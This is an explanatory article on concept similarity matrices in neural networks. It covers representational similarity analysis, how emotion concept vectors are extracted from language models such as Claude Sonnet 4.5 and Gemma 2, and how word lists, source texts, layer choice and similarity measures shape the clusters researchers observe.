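# Similarity matrices of concept vectors: how conceptual clusters in neural networks are observed and misread

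## What a concept similarity matrix is

A concept similarity matrix is a square table that compares a neural network's internal activity for different concepts. Each concept has a row and a column, and the number in the cell where the "dog" row meets the "cat" column measures how similar the network's activity is for those two concepts. Researchers use these tables to see whether concepts fall into groups, for example whether animals resemble one another more than they resemble vehicles. Psychologists and neuroscientists used such tables long before anyone applied them to language models, and much of the vocabulary comes from their fields.

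### From activity to a vector

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes a new list to the next layer. Each position in the list is a neuron, so a layer with 4,000 neurons produces 4,000 numbers. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the network as a composition of functions, one for each layer, so the activity at layer 5 is the result of applying the first five functions to the input.

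Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a separate list of numbers for each token. A ten-token sentence in a forty-layer model therefore yields 400 lists. An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input or, in a language model, one token.

A list of numbers is also a vector, which gives the position of a point. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes brain activity this way, as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. On this view, the content lies in the pattern across many neurons, and no single neuron has to stand for dogs. If texts about dogs reliably produce activations in one region of the space, and texts about trucks produce them in another, then a typical point from each region can stand for the concept. Such a point is called a *concept vector*,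 and one way to get it for dogs is to average the activations from many texts about dogs.

That step assumes that the vector represents a concept. Averaging the activations for any collection of texts produces a vector, even if the texts have nothing in common. In *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025) note that calling a pattern a representation implies that the system uses it for some computation, or at least that it carries information about the thing in question. Similarities can still be computed between vectors that meet neither condition.

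### Comparing the vectors

The simplest way to compare two vectors is the *inner product*: multiply them position by position and add up the results. Suppose a toy network has two neurons, and its concept vectors are (2, 1) for dog and (1, 2) for cat. The inner product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. This number grows when the vectors point the same way, but it also grows when they are merely long. *Cosine similarity* removes the effect of length by dividing the inner product by the product of the two lengths:

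cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Both toy vectors have length √5, so their cosine similarity is 4/5, or 0.8. If the cat vector were twice as long, at (2, 4), the inner product would double to 8, but the cosine would stay at 0.8. Cosine similarity ranges from 1, for vectors that point in the same direction, through 0, for vectors at right angles, to −1, for vectors in opposite directions.

The *similarity matrix* for K concepts has K rows and K columns, and the entry in row i and column j is the similarity of concept vectors i and j. If the entries are plain inner products, it is a Gram matrix. If they are cosines, every entry on the diagonal is 1, because the angle between a vector and itself is zero. The half above the diagonal mirrors the half below, so the matrix contains six distinct comparisons for four concepts and 4,950 for a hundred.

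Here are two possible matrices for the concepts dog, cat, car and truck.

**Matrix A**

| | dog | cat | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **cat** | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **car** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| **truck** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

**Matrix B**

| | dog | cat | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **cat** | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
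| **car** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| **truck** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

The average similarity between different concepts is 0.4 in both matrices. In A, two pairs have a similarity of 0.8 and four have 0.2, while in B all six pairs have 0.4. But A has two square blocks of high values along its diagonal, one for the animals and one for the vehicles, and B has none. A summary number such as the average cannot distinguish A from B, which is why we look at the whole table.

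Neuroscientists more often work with a *dissimilarity matrix*. Each entry is usually 1 minus the correlation of two patterns, a measure closely related to cosine similarity, so it is 0 for perfectly correlated patterns, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for perfect opposites. Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, prefers this form because the entries behave like distances, with 0 for identical patterns. Subtracting each entry of matrix A from 1 gives zeros on the diagonal, 0.2 within each pair and 0.8 between pairs. The blocks now have low values instead of high ones, so a reader of a coloured figure has to check whether it shows similarity or dissimilarity.

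The table also shows more than whether two categories differ. A common test for such a difference trains a classifier, a program that guesses the category from the activity. Kriegeskorte and Kievit drew ten hypothetical arrangements of points, and the two categories could be told apart in eight of them. In some of the eight, the categories formed separate clusters. In others, the points of both categories lay in one cloud with a boundary through it, or the items of one category coincided while those of the other stood apart. A classifier might succeed on all of these arrangements, even though their matrices look quite different.

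### Why different networks can share a matrix

Two networks with the same design and training data may still end up with entirely different neurons, because training starts from random weights. Neuron 17 in one network has no natural counterpart in the other. Networks with different designs may also have different numbers of neurons, so their activations cannot be matched without a further mapping. A similarity matrix avoids this problem because its rows and columns stand for concepts. Four concepts give a four-by-four matrix whether the layer has a hundred neurons or ten thousand.

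The mathematical reason this works is that inner products do not change under rotation. Turn the toy vectors a quarter of a circle, and dog moves from (2, 1) to (−1, 2) while cat moves from (1, 2) to (−2, 1). Every number is different or in a different place, but the inner product is (−1) × (−2) + 2 × 1 = 4, as before. In general, a rotation is multiplication by a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. So

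(Qx) · (Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy = xᵀy = x · y

Lengths are also unchanged, so cosines stay the same. The same proof applies to reflections and any reordering of the neurons. Mathematicians call all of these orthogonal transformations.

There are two good reasons to want a measure that ignores rotation. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, note that the next layer's weights can compensate for a rotation of the current layer, leaving the network's output unchanged. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, add that if the initial weights favour no direction, training on rotated activations follows the same distribution of paths as training on the originals. Another advantage of the Gram matrix is that two sets of vectors with the same matrix can differ only by a rotation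 or reflection, so it discards the arrangement's orientation but keeps its shape. A cosine matrix also discards the vectors' lengths.

Stretching the vectors, unlike rotating them, changes their cosines. If the first coordinate of the toy vectors is multiplied by 3, dog becomes (6, 1), cat becomes (3, 2), and their cosine rises from 0.8 to about 0.91. Some researchers have argued for measures that ignore both stretches and rotations, because a following layer could undo either. Kornblith and colleagues showed that once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are items to compare, a measure that ignores every reversible linear transformation gives the same score to any two arrangements of full rank, in which no item's vector is a weighted sum of the others. A layer with thousands of neurons has far more than the four needed to compare four concept vectors. Such a measure would give the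 same score to the arrangements behind matrices A and B, because some stretch would turn one into the other.

However, because a Gram matrix is sensitive to changes other than rotation, it can differ between two equally good codes, as Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found with a very small model. Four neurons respond to directions on a circle, with preferred directions a quarter-turn apart, and the test items are four directions with the same spacing. If the preferred directions coincide with the test directions, each item activates a single neuron and every off-diagonal entry is 0. If all the preferred directions shift by 45 degrees, each item activates two neurons and shares one with each neighbour, so the entries for neighbouring items rise to 0.5. A linear readout, with its weights adjusted for the shift, recovers the direction perfectly in both cases. So although identical Gram matrices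 guarantee identical arrangements, two networks with different matrices may still be able to do the same things.

### From Shepard and Chipman to representational similarity analysis

The idea of comparing relations instead of things came from psychology. In 1970, the psychologists Shepard and Chipman proposed that the relations among mental representations resemble the relations among the objects they represent. An older theory held that each representation resembles its own object, so that the representation of a tomato has some of the tomato's redness and roundness. Shepard and Chipman argued that the internal representation of a square need not be square, but should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. They called this match between two sets of relations a second-order isomorphism. Psychologists already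 had a technique for displaying such relations, multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of distances into a map with similar items close together.

Others applied the idea to measured activity. Kriegeskorte credits Laakso and Cottrell with comparing artificial networks in 2000 by correlating the dissimilarities among their activity patterns, and lists several studies that analysed brain activity in a similar way. But neuroscience lacked a general procedure for relating brain scans, recordings from single cells, computer models and behavioural data. Researchers could not tell which unit of a model corresponded to which point in a scan.

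In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed computing a dissimilarity matrix for each system instead of searching for that correspondence. Their method, known as RSA, compares two systems by correlating the entries of their matrices. One matrix can be a *hypothesis matrix*, which a researcher writes down in advance from a theory or from human judgements to see how well the measured matrix agrees with it. The paper demonstrated RSA on brain scans of people looking at objects, relating early visual cortex and a region that responds to faces to computational models of varying complexity.

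In the running example, a researcher who expects the network to separate animals from vehicles writes a hypothesis matrix with 1 for dog–cat and car–truck and 0 for the other four pairs. The six entries of matrix A follow this pattern exactly, so their correlation with the hypothesis is 1. A rival hypothesis, that the network groups words by spelling, might assign 1 to cat–car, which share their first two letters, and 0 to the other pairs. Its correlation with A is about −0.32. Neither correlation is defined for matrix B, because its entries are all equal.

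Even a perfect correlation doesn't show which property makes the representations similar. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, observe that if a dog's representation is closer to a cow's than to a car's, the reason could be that both are alive, or natural, or similar in size or shape. Matrix A is ambiguous in the same way, because "animals against vehicles" and "small things against large things" give the same hypothesis matrix for its four concepts. Only a larger set, with a mouse and a toy car or an elephant in it, could distinguish the two hypotheses.

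Some of the strongest early evidence for the approach came from comparing humans and monkeys. Kriegeskorte reviews work on the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, that used scans for the humans and recordings of single cells for the monkeys. No neuron-to-neuron mapping was available, and Kriegeskorte doubts that a precise one exists even between two members of one species. The dissimilarity matrices still correlated, and both showed the same broad categories, though human cortex seemed to separate human faces better and monkey cortex seemed to separate monkey and ape faces better. Several computational models of vision matched the cortical matrices poorly.

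RSA has since become a standard tool. *The topology of representational geometry* reports more than 3,300 citations of *Representational similarity analysis*. In machine learning, Kornblith and colleagues used an index that compares two similarity matrices to match layers across networks with different random starts and different widths, where earlier indexes had failed. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) uses hypothesis matrices to track how word vectors in language models change during training.

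### Diffuse, structured and crystallisation

A null model describes what a similarity matrix would look like if the structure in question were absent. A matrix is *diffuse* if its off-diagonal entries vary no more than a stated null model predicts, and *structured* if they form a pattern, such as blocks, beyond what the null model predicts. Matrix B is the extreme case of a diffuse matrix because its off-diagonal entries are all equal. Its concepts are still fairly similar to one another, so "diffuse" does not mean "dissimilar". Matrix A looks structured, although six comparisons are very few for ruling out chance.

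Other writers use these words differently. In the simulations of Mahner and colleagues, "diffuse" describes items that each belong a little to many overlapping dimensions rather than falling into clear clusters. Their usage describes what produced the matrix, while the definition above concerns only its entries.

*Crystallisation* is the change of a similarity matrix from diffuse to structured, either over the course of training or over the length of a prompt, the text that a user gives a language model. The word is a metaphor with no agreed technical definition. *Adaptive Memory Crystallization for Autonomous AI Agent Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses it for a different process, in which each experience that a software agent has stored has a crystallisation score and passes from "liquid" through "glass" to "crystal" as the memory becomes more stable. *Feature Lottery?* (2026)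 covers a closer subject, which it calls "concept emergence": the moment in training when a network's vectors can first be divided into a given number of prototypes that correspond to the classes in the data. A network could pass that point while the matrix of its concept vectors still looked diffuse by some null models and structured by others, so anyone claiming that concepts have crystallised needs to specify the measure and the null model they used.

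## Getting one vector for each concept

Much of the pattern in a similarity matrix depends on choices researchers make before they compare any vectors. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. They had to choose which emotions to include, what the model should read about each, which tokens and layer to use, and how to turn thousands of activations into one vector. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) later repeated the work on Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. Others have changed the texts or the method, so for emotions we can see how much each choice matters.

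### Kinds of concept vector

The easiest concept vector to get is a token's *input embedding*. A language model stores one for every token in its vocabulary and looks it up before the first layer runs, so a researcher can get the vector for "afraid" without running the model. But a token's input embedding is the same in every sentence, so "content" has one vector whether it means satisfied or refers to what is in a box. Many concepts also have no single embedding because the words for them are split into several tokens. Of the 171 emotion words in the Claude study, 31 take up more than one token in Gemma 2, including "grief-stricken".

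At the other end of the network, the *unembedding matrix* turns the last layer's activations into a score for each possible next token. It also has one vector per token, and moving the activations in that vector's direction raises the token's score. These vectors capture what leads a model to write a word, but each represents a particular spelling rather than a concept. When Hollowell looked for the tokens closest to Gemma's vector for "angry", the top five were three versions of "anger" along with "rage" and "angrily". Anyone who wants a single vector for anger has to pick one of these tokens' vectors or combine them.

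Averaged activations avoid both problems, because the model reads whole texts and the concept's name doesn't have to appear in them. But the average also contains everything else the texts have in common, such as being in English and being stories. A *difference of means* subtracts the average for a set of comparison texts, leaving only what distinguishes the concept's texts from the comparison texts.

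Subtracting the mean makes the cosine between two concepts depend on which other concepts are in the list, even though the network's vectors for those two haven't changed. Suppose the vector for dog is (2, 1) and the vector for cat is (1, 2), which gives a cosine of 0.8. If these are the only two concepts, their mean is (1.5, 1.5), and subtracting it leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). These point in opposite directions, so the cosine becomes −1. If the list also includes a truck at (−3, −3), the mean of all three is (0, 0), and the cosine between dog and cat stays at 0.8.

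A concept vector can also come from a classifier. Logistic regression learns a weight for each neuron so that the weighted sum predicts whether a text involves the concept, and the list of weights can serve as the vector. These weights capture whatever separates the training examples, including accidents of how they were written. Sofroniew and colleagues trained such a classifier on dialogues in which a character had one of 15 emotions, sometimes without showing it. On new dialogues of the same types, it picked the right emotion between 39% and 83% of the time, against about 7% by chance. On ordinary documents, its vectors responded only weakly, and the passages with the strongest responses had little emotional content. The researchers suspected that the classifier had learned quirks of the training data.

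Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, train a separate classifier for each pair of emotions instead of computing a vector for each emotion. They use the classifier's accuracy on held-out texts as the distance between the two emotions. One drawback is that accuracy cannot exceed 1, so all perfectly separated pairs get the same distance. In Gemma 2 9B, one of their models, the average accuracy was above 0.9 at every layer, which leaves little room for differences. They report that their main findings also hold with cosine distances.

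All of these methods need a list of concepts, or at least of words, in advance, but a *sparse autoencoder* does not. It is a second network that learns to rebuild activations as weighted sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary vector is a candidate concept, which researchers interpret afterwards by looking at the texts in which it is active. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) used a dictionary of about 16,000 vectors for one layer of the small Gemma 2 2B model.

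These vectors can also reflect properties unrelated to the concept. Li and colleagues searched dictionary vectors for parallelograms, in which the step from "man" to "woman" matches the step from "king" to "queen", and at first found mostly noise. In the activations of an early layer, they found that the direction of greatest variation mainly followed word length. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" or "Bern", which distorted the country-to-capital pattern. Removing such directions made the parallelograms in the activations far clearer. A similarity matrix of the uncorrected vectors would have grouped concepts partly by the length of their names.

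### The recipe for 171 emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues used differences of means. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 story topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories for each combination of topic and emotion, giving 1,200 stories per emotion and up to 205,200 in total. Every emotion has the same topics, so the difference between anger and calm, for example, cannot come from one having more stories about fences.

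The model was prompted to write about a character who feels the emotion, without using the emotion word or its direct synonyms. It had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and thoughts. In one story for "nervous", a player paces outside a coach's office and keeps wiping their sweaty palms on their jeans.

The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The rest of the recipe is arithmetic:

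1. For each story, average the activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. For each emotion e, average the results over its stories. Call this m(e).
3. Subtract the mean over all 171 emotions, which removes what the stories share: d(e) = m(e) − mean of m.
4. Remove the directions that vary even in unemotional text: v(e) = d(e) − Σₖ (d(e) · pₖ) pₖ.

The vectors pₖ in the last step are *principal components*. The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The researchers computed these components from activations on neutral dialogues, such as factual questions and coding help, and used as many as they needed to account for 50% of the variance. If there were only one component, (1, 0), the formula would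 turn (3, 4) into (0, 4).

Sofroniew and colleagues say that their qualitative findings also hold without this last step. In Gemma, it removed 18% of the variance in the emotion vectors but raised the agreement with human ratings, described below, by only 0.04 to 0.05.

Psychologists often describe emotions with two dimensions: *valence*, or how pleasant an emotion is, and *arousal*, or how intense and activated it is. Joy and contentment are both pleasant, but joy has higher arousal. To see whether Claude's 171 emotion vectors had a similar layout, the researchers computed the vectors' principal components. The first accounted for about 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for about 15% and ran from serene and reflective states to angry and playful ones. For the 45 words that had human ratings from a 1977 study, position on the first component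 correlated with rated valence at 0.81, and position on the second correlated with rated arousal at 0.66.

The researchers did not find this surprising. They expected that even a simple word-embedding model might show something similar, and they treated the result as a sanity check on the vectors.

Hollowell wanted to change only the model, but could not do so exactly. Sofroniew and colleagues had not released their code, stories or neutral dialogues. They described the layer as about two-thirds of the way through the model, but Anthropic does not disclose the model's depth. They also did not say how the cleanup in step 4 worked across layers, or whether they had computed the principal components from all 171 emotions or only the 45 with ratings.

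Hollowell chose a rule for each gap and published it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new stories from the same prompts, along with 500 neutral dialogues. Hollowell used layer 31 of Gemma's 46 as the two-thirds point, ran the cleanup separately at each layer, and computed the principal components from all 171 emotions. Hollowell also read 300 of the stories and judged that 298 conveyed the intended emotion. One of the two that failed, written for "perplexed", depicted guilt instead. No second reader checked these judgements.

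The vectors from Gemma resemble those from Claude:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on first component | about 26–27% | 26.7% |
| Variance on second component | about 14–15% | 13.4% |
| First component and rated valence | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Second component and rated arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Claude's correlations are given as ranges because a caption and the axis labels in the original figures differ slightly. Forty-five emotions are too few to conclude that Claude tracks valence more closely than Gemma. When Hollowell resampled the emotions, the 95% interval for Gemma's correlation was 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal, and Claude's values fall inside these intervals.

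A follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), covered six Gemma 2 models, in three sizes, each with and without extra training to follow instructions. The valence correlation lies between 0.71 and 0.78 in all six, while the arousal correlation varies from 0.36 to 0.67. Most of the choices below also affect arousal more than valence.

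### How the concept list shapes the picture

In Gemma, 93 of the 171 emotions fall on the negative side of the valence axis. This could reflect either a negative bias in the model or a word list that contains more unpleasant emotions than pleasant ones.

Hollowell used a residual test to separate the two explanations. For the 161 words covered by a larger set of human ratings, Hollowell fitted a line that predicts each word's position on Gemma's first component from its rated valence, then checked whether the actual positions tended to be more negative than predicted. The median gap was 0.05 standard deviations in the positive direction. The ratings alone put 101 of the 161 words on the negative side, and only 88 were there in Gemma, so the tilt came from the list.

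This test could only have revealed an uneven lean, because a fitted line normally absorbs any shift that affects all the words equally. A uniform lean would also be hard to define, because the recipe subtracts the mean over emotions. Zero is therefore the average of the list, and "negative" means less pleasant than the average word on it. A list with more words for misery would move some mildly unpleasant emotions to the positive side.

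The arousal axis also depends on the list of emotions. When Hollowell recomputed the principal components from only the 45 rated emotions, arousal no longer lined up with the second component. With random subsets of 27 emotions, it failed to line up about two-thirds of the time, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. This probably explains why Sun and colleagues, who had analysed 27 emotions in three other models, found no single component that captured arousal well.

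A likely reason is that Gemma's second and third components are close in size, at 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. When two components are nearly tied, dropping some words can easily mix them or swap their order. The components still contain information about arousal, since a weighted combination of several of them, fitted to human ratings, reaches a correlation of 0.89 in Gemma. If the vectors stay fixed, dropping words changes the second component but leaves the remaining cosines in the matrix the same. Hollowell declined to count arousal as replicated, despite a correlation almost identical to the original, because the axis appeared only with the full word list and only in later layers.

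The word list also determines how much of the matrix consists of near-synonyms. It includes "afraid", "scared", "frightened" and "terrified", and in Gemma the cosine between "afraid" and each of the others is at least 0.93. These four words form a bright four-by-four square in any ordering that puts them together. A list with one word for fear would have a single row there. The size of a block can therefore reflect how many words English has for something, or how many of them the researcher included.

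### Texts, tokens and senses

Gemma's vectors come from stories that Claude wrote. Hollowell describes the result as a property of how Gemma represents emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction. Using the same author for both models avoids mixing differences in the writing with differences in the representations, but any habits of that author affect both matrices.

Those habits can carry a lot of information. In the follow-up, Hollowell split the 100 topics in half and tried to match each emotion's stories in one half with its stories in the other, using only word counts. The matches were right about 88% of the time, with 171 emotions to choose from. Removing the emotion names made no difference. If fearful characters always have racing hearts, the vectors for fearful emotions may be similar because their stories all mention racing hearts.

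van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested the author's influence directly. They had two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma 4 E4B, each write nine stories for every one of the same 171 emotions, and then extracted vectors from both models with both sets. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer between the second component and rated arousal.

| | Stories by Apertus | Stories by Gemma |
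|---|---|---|
| **Vectors from Apertus** | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| **Vectors from Gemma** | 0.21 | 0.41 |

Gemma's stories gave a clearer arousal axis in both models, so the explanation cannot be that each model works best with its own stories. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories contain more cues about intensity, but they did not check. Valence depended much less on which model wrote the stories, with peaks between 0.72 and 0.83 in all four combinations of model and story source.

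Writing more stories of the same kind would not fix this. In the six Gemma 2 models, Hollowell resampled the 1,200 stories for each emotion and recomputed the similarity matrices. In every model, 95% of the pairs of resampled matrices had a similarity of at least 0.9976. This means there are enough stories, but the similarity would be just as high if they all had the same bias.

One remedy is to use text written by people. Choi and Weber used Reddit comments that human raters had labelled with emotions. The layout of the emotions matched human valence and arousal ratings better than chance at 36 of 42 layers in Gemma 2 9B and at 17 of 32 in Mistral 7B, so the general arrangement does not depend on using stories written by a language model. However, they asked each model to name the emotion in each comment and kept only those it got right, about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral. That left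 enough examples for 20 emotions in one model and 16 in the other, and the remaining comments may be unusually clear cases.

Hollowell also checked Gemma's matrix against text that Claude had not written for the purpose. For 723 documents from public collections, Hollowell measured how strongly each token's activation pointed along each emotion vector, then correlated these readings for every pair of emotions. The resulting correlations agreed with the cosine matrix at 0.907. This is weaker support than it seems, because some of the agreement follows from the arithmetic. If activations varied equally in all directions, the correlation between the readings for two vectors would equal the cosine between them, whatever the vectors stood for. Real activations do not vary equally, so the agreement was not certain in advance.

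The texts also determine which sense of a word the vector represents. "Mad" can mean angry or insane, and "content" can be an adjective or a noun. The story prompt asks for a character who is "feeling" the word, which rules out most of the unwanted senses, and in Gemma "mad" ends up among the anger words and "content" among the calm ones. The prompt still leaves the story writer some choice of sense. If Claude had written half of the stories for a word in one sense and half in another, the average would fall between the vectors for the two senses. If those vectors were (2, 0) and (0, 2), the average would be (1, 1), with a cosine of about 0.71 to each. The matrix would then show a concept moderately similar to two different groups, with no sign that its row mixed two meanings.

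The choice of tokens also matters, sometimes in a way that can't be seen in the similarity matrix. Sofroniew and colleagues created dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant had different emotions. They extracted one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever was speaking and another for the emotion of the other party. For the same emotion, the two vectors were nearly at right angles. But the two 171-by-171 matrices were very similar, since rotating a whole set of vectors doesn't change the similarities within it. A researcher who saw only the matrices could easily mistake two separate representations for one.

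### Which layer to read

Layers also differ in what they represent. Sofroniew and colleagues compared sentences saying that someone felt an emotion with sentences saying that someone did not. In early layers, the emotion's vector responded similarly to the emotion word in both. By the late layers, the response had almost disappeared in the negated sentences. A similarity matrix from an early layer therefore depends more on the words themselves, and less on their context, than one from a later layer.

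For Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell computed the similarity matrix at all 46 layers, numbered 0 to 45, and compared each with the one at layer 31 by treating both matrices as lists of entries and taking the cosine between the lists. The second column below gives the average result, and the third gives the number of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours that are the same as at layer 31.

| Layers | Similarity to layer 31 | Neighbours shared, out of 10 | Valence correlation |
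|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 0.887 | 6.9 | 0.465 |
| 12–21 | 0.898 | 7.1 | 0.476 |
| 22–26 | 0.978 | 8.8 | 0.685 |
| 27–34 | 0.999 | 9.8 | 0.735 |
| 35–40 | 0.998 | 9.6 | 0.735 |
| 41–45 | 0.949 | 8.5 | 0.648 |

From layer 27 to layer 40, the choice of layer hardly matters. The matrix changes most between layers 22 and 26, and changes slightly again near the end, where Gemma prepares its output. The matrices from the early layers have a similarity of almost 0.89 to the one from layer 31, and even the matrix from the input embeddings reaches 0.88.

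Figures this high are somewhat suspect, because the cosine between two matrices can be large for trivial reasons. Matrices A and B, the four-concept examples with and without blocks, have a cosine of 0.93. Part of that comes from the diagonal, which is all 1s in both matrices, and leaving it out lowers the cosine to 0.82. The cosine is still high because the off-diagonal entries are all positive and average 0.4 in both matrices.

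A common mean does not inflate the emotion figures. Hollowell repeated the comparison with Pearson correlation, which subtracts each matrix's average entry, and no value changed by more than about 0.00004. The recipe had already subtracted the mean vector, so the positive and negative cosines average to nearly zero.

Hollowell does not say whether the diagonal was included, but we can estimate its effect. If the principal components account for shares s₁, s₂, … of the variance, the *participation ratio*, 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …), measures how many components effectively share it. For n vectors of equal length with a mean of zero, the squared entries of the cosine matrix add up to n² divided by this ratio. The follow-up study reports a ratio of 8.39 for this model at layer 31, so the total is about 171² / 8.39, or 3,485. The diagonal contributes 171 of that, about 5%. If the total is similar at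 the early layers, removing the diagonal would lower their similarity from 0.89 to about 0.88.

So neither the diagonal nor a common mean explains the high values. But the same arithmetic shows that two layers scoring 0.89 can still have real differences. Each component contributes to the total in proportion to the square of its share of the variance. The first component, which mostly tracks valence, has 26.7% of the variance, so it contributes roughly 0.267² × 8.39, or 60%. Two layers that agreed only on that component would score about 0.6. The neighbour counts are more sensitive to detail, and in the early layers about three of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours differ from those at layer 31.

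The representation of arousal changes more across layers than the overall similarity suggests. With the direction of the axis held fixed, the correlation between Gemma's second component and rated arousal is 0.47 at layer 17, −0.41 at layer 26 and 0.67 at layer 31. Before layer 27, arousal correlates more strongly with the first or third component than with the second.

Changing the layer by one can change the result. Hollowell used layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, rounding down from two-thirds of its 26 layers (17.33). The arousal correlation there was 0.499, compared with 0.668 in the 27B model, so arousal seemed to become clearer in larger models. At layer 18 of the 2B model, the correlation was 0.656, which eliminated nearly all of the difference.

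The two-thirds rule also doesn't carry over to every model. In Apertus-8B, van der Ben and colleagues found almost no correlation between the first component and valence in the first half of the network, then a steep rise to more than 0.60 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma 4 E4B, using the stories written by Apertus, the correlation reached 0.79 at layer 13 of 42, fell to nearly zero by layer 18 and recovered only to about 0.2 in the last layers. At two-thirds depth in Gemma, a researcher would have found little sign of valence on the first component. But an index comparing whole similarity matrices was at least 0.73 for every pair of layers in that model, so most of the arrangement survived even though the valence axis, which made it easy to interpret, was no longer the first component.

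## Choosing a similarity measure and removing what all vectors share

The same concept vectors can give very different similarity matrices, depending on the similarity measure and on whether the researcher first removes what all the vectors have in common. Either choice can hide a block, reveal one or change the sign of an entry.

### What each measure ignores

Every similarity measure ignores some changes to the vectors and responds to others. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that a claim about a network's representations is incomplete until it specifies which changes count as only a different description of the same representation. The common measures ignore the following changes.

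| Measure | How it compares two vectors | What leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product | Multiplies them position by position and adds up | Rotating all the vectors |
| Cosine | Divides the inner product by both lengths | Rotating all the vectors; changing any vector's length |
| Correlation | Subtracts from each vector the average of its own entries, then takes the cosine | Changing any vector's length; adding one number to all of its entries |
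| Euclidean distance | Measures the straight line between them | Rotating all the vectors; shifting them all by the same amount |
| Manhattan distance | Adds up the absolute differences at each position | Shifting all the vectors by the same amount |
| Rank correlation | Replaces each entry by its rank within the vector, then correlates | Any change that keeps the order of a vector's entries |

For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so both measures rank pairs of concepts by similarity in the same order. The rankings can differ when the vectors have different lengths. For example, the toy vectors for dog, (2, 1), and cat, (1, 2), are about 1.4 apart. Doubling the cat vector increases the distance to 3 but leaves the cosine at 0.8. The better measure depends on whether the vectors' lengths are meaningful.

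Correlation, the usual choice in neuroscience, is nearly the same as cosine for most language-model vectors. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested both on 19 encoders, models that turn a sentence into a vector, and their scores for agreement with human labels differed by at most 0.0002. Correlation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry. This doesn't remove what the concepts share, which requires subtracting the same vector from every concept's vector.

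Rank correlation reduces the influence of very large entries. The vectors (100, 3, 1, 2) and (100, 1, 3, 2) have a cosine of 0.9996, almost entirely because of the first entry. Their ranks are (4, 3, 1, 2) and (4, 1, 3, 2), which have a correlation of only 0.2. Manhattan distance also gives large entries less weight than Euclidean distance does, because it doesn't square the differences.

The drawback of both measures is that they depend on the individual neurons. The points (0, 0) and (1, 0) are 1 apart by Manhattan distance, but rotating them 45 degrees about the origin moves the second point to about (0.71, 0.71) and increases the distance to about 1.41. A researcher who uses these measures therefore has to assume that the neurons' axes matter.

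### Why unrelated texts look alike

Cosine similarity depends on where the origin is, so it changes when all the vectors shift together. Take dog at (2, 1), cat at (1, 2) and truck at (−3, −3). The cosine is 0.8 for dog and cat and −0.95 for dog and truck. If every vector also contains a shared component of (10, 10), they become (12, 11), (11, 12) and (7, 7). The cosine is now 0.996 for dog and cat and 0.999 for dog and truck. Both values are close to 1, and their order has reversed, so dog seems more similar to truck than to cat. The Euclidean distances are unchanged, at 1.4 for dog and cat and 6.4 for dog and truck.

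Language models often produce vectors of this kind. In 2019, Ethayarajh found that vectors from two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, occupied a narrow cone, so even unrelated inputs had high cosine similarity. This is known as anisotropy. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel showed that a few "rogue dimensions", neurons with unusually large values, could dominate the cosine similarity and hide differences in the rest of the vector.

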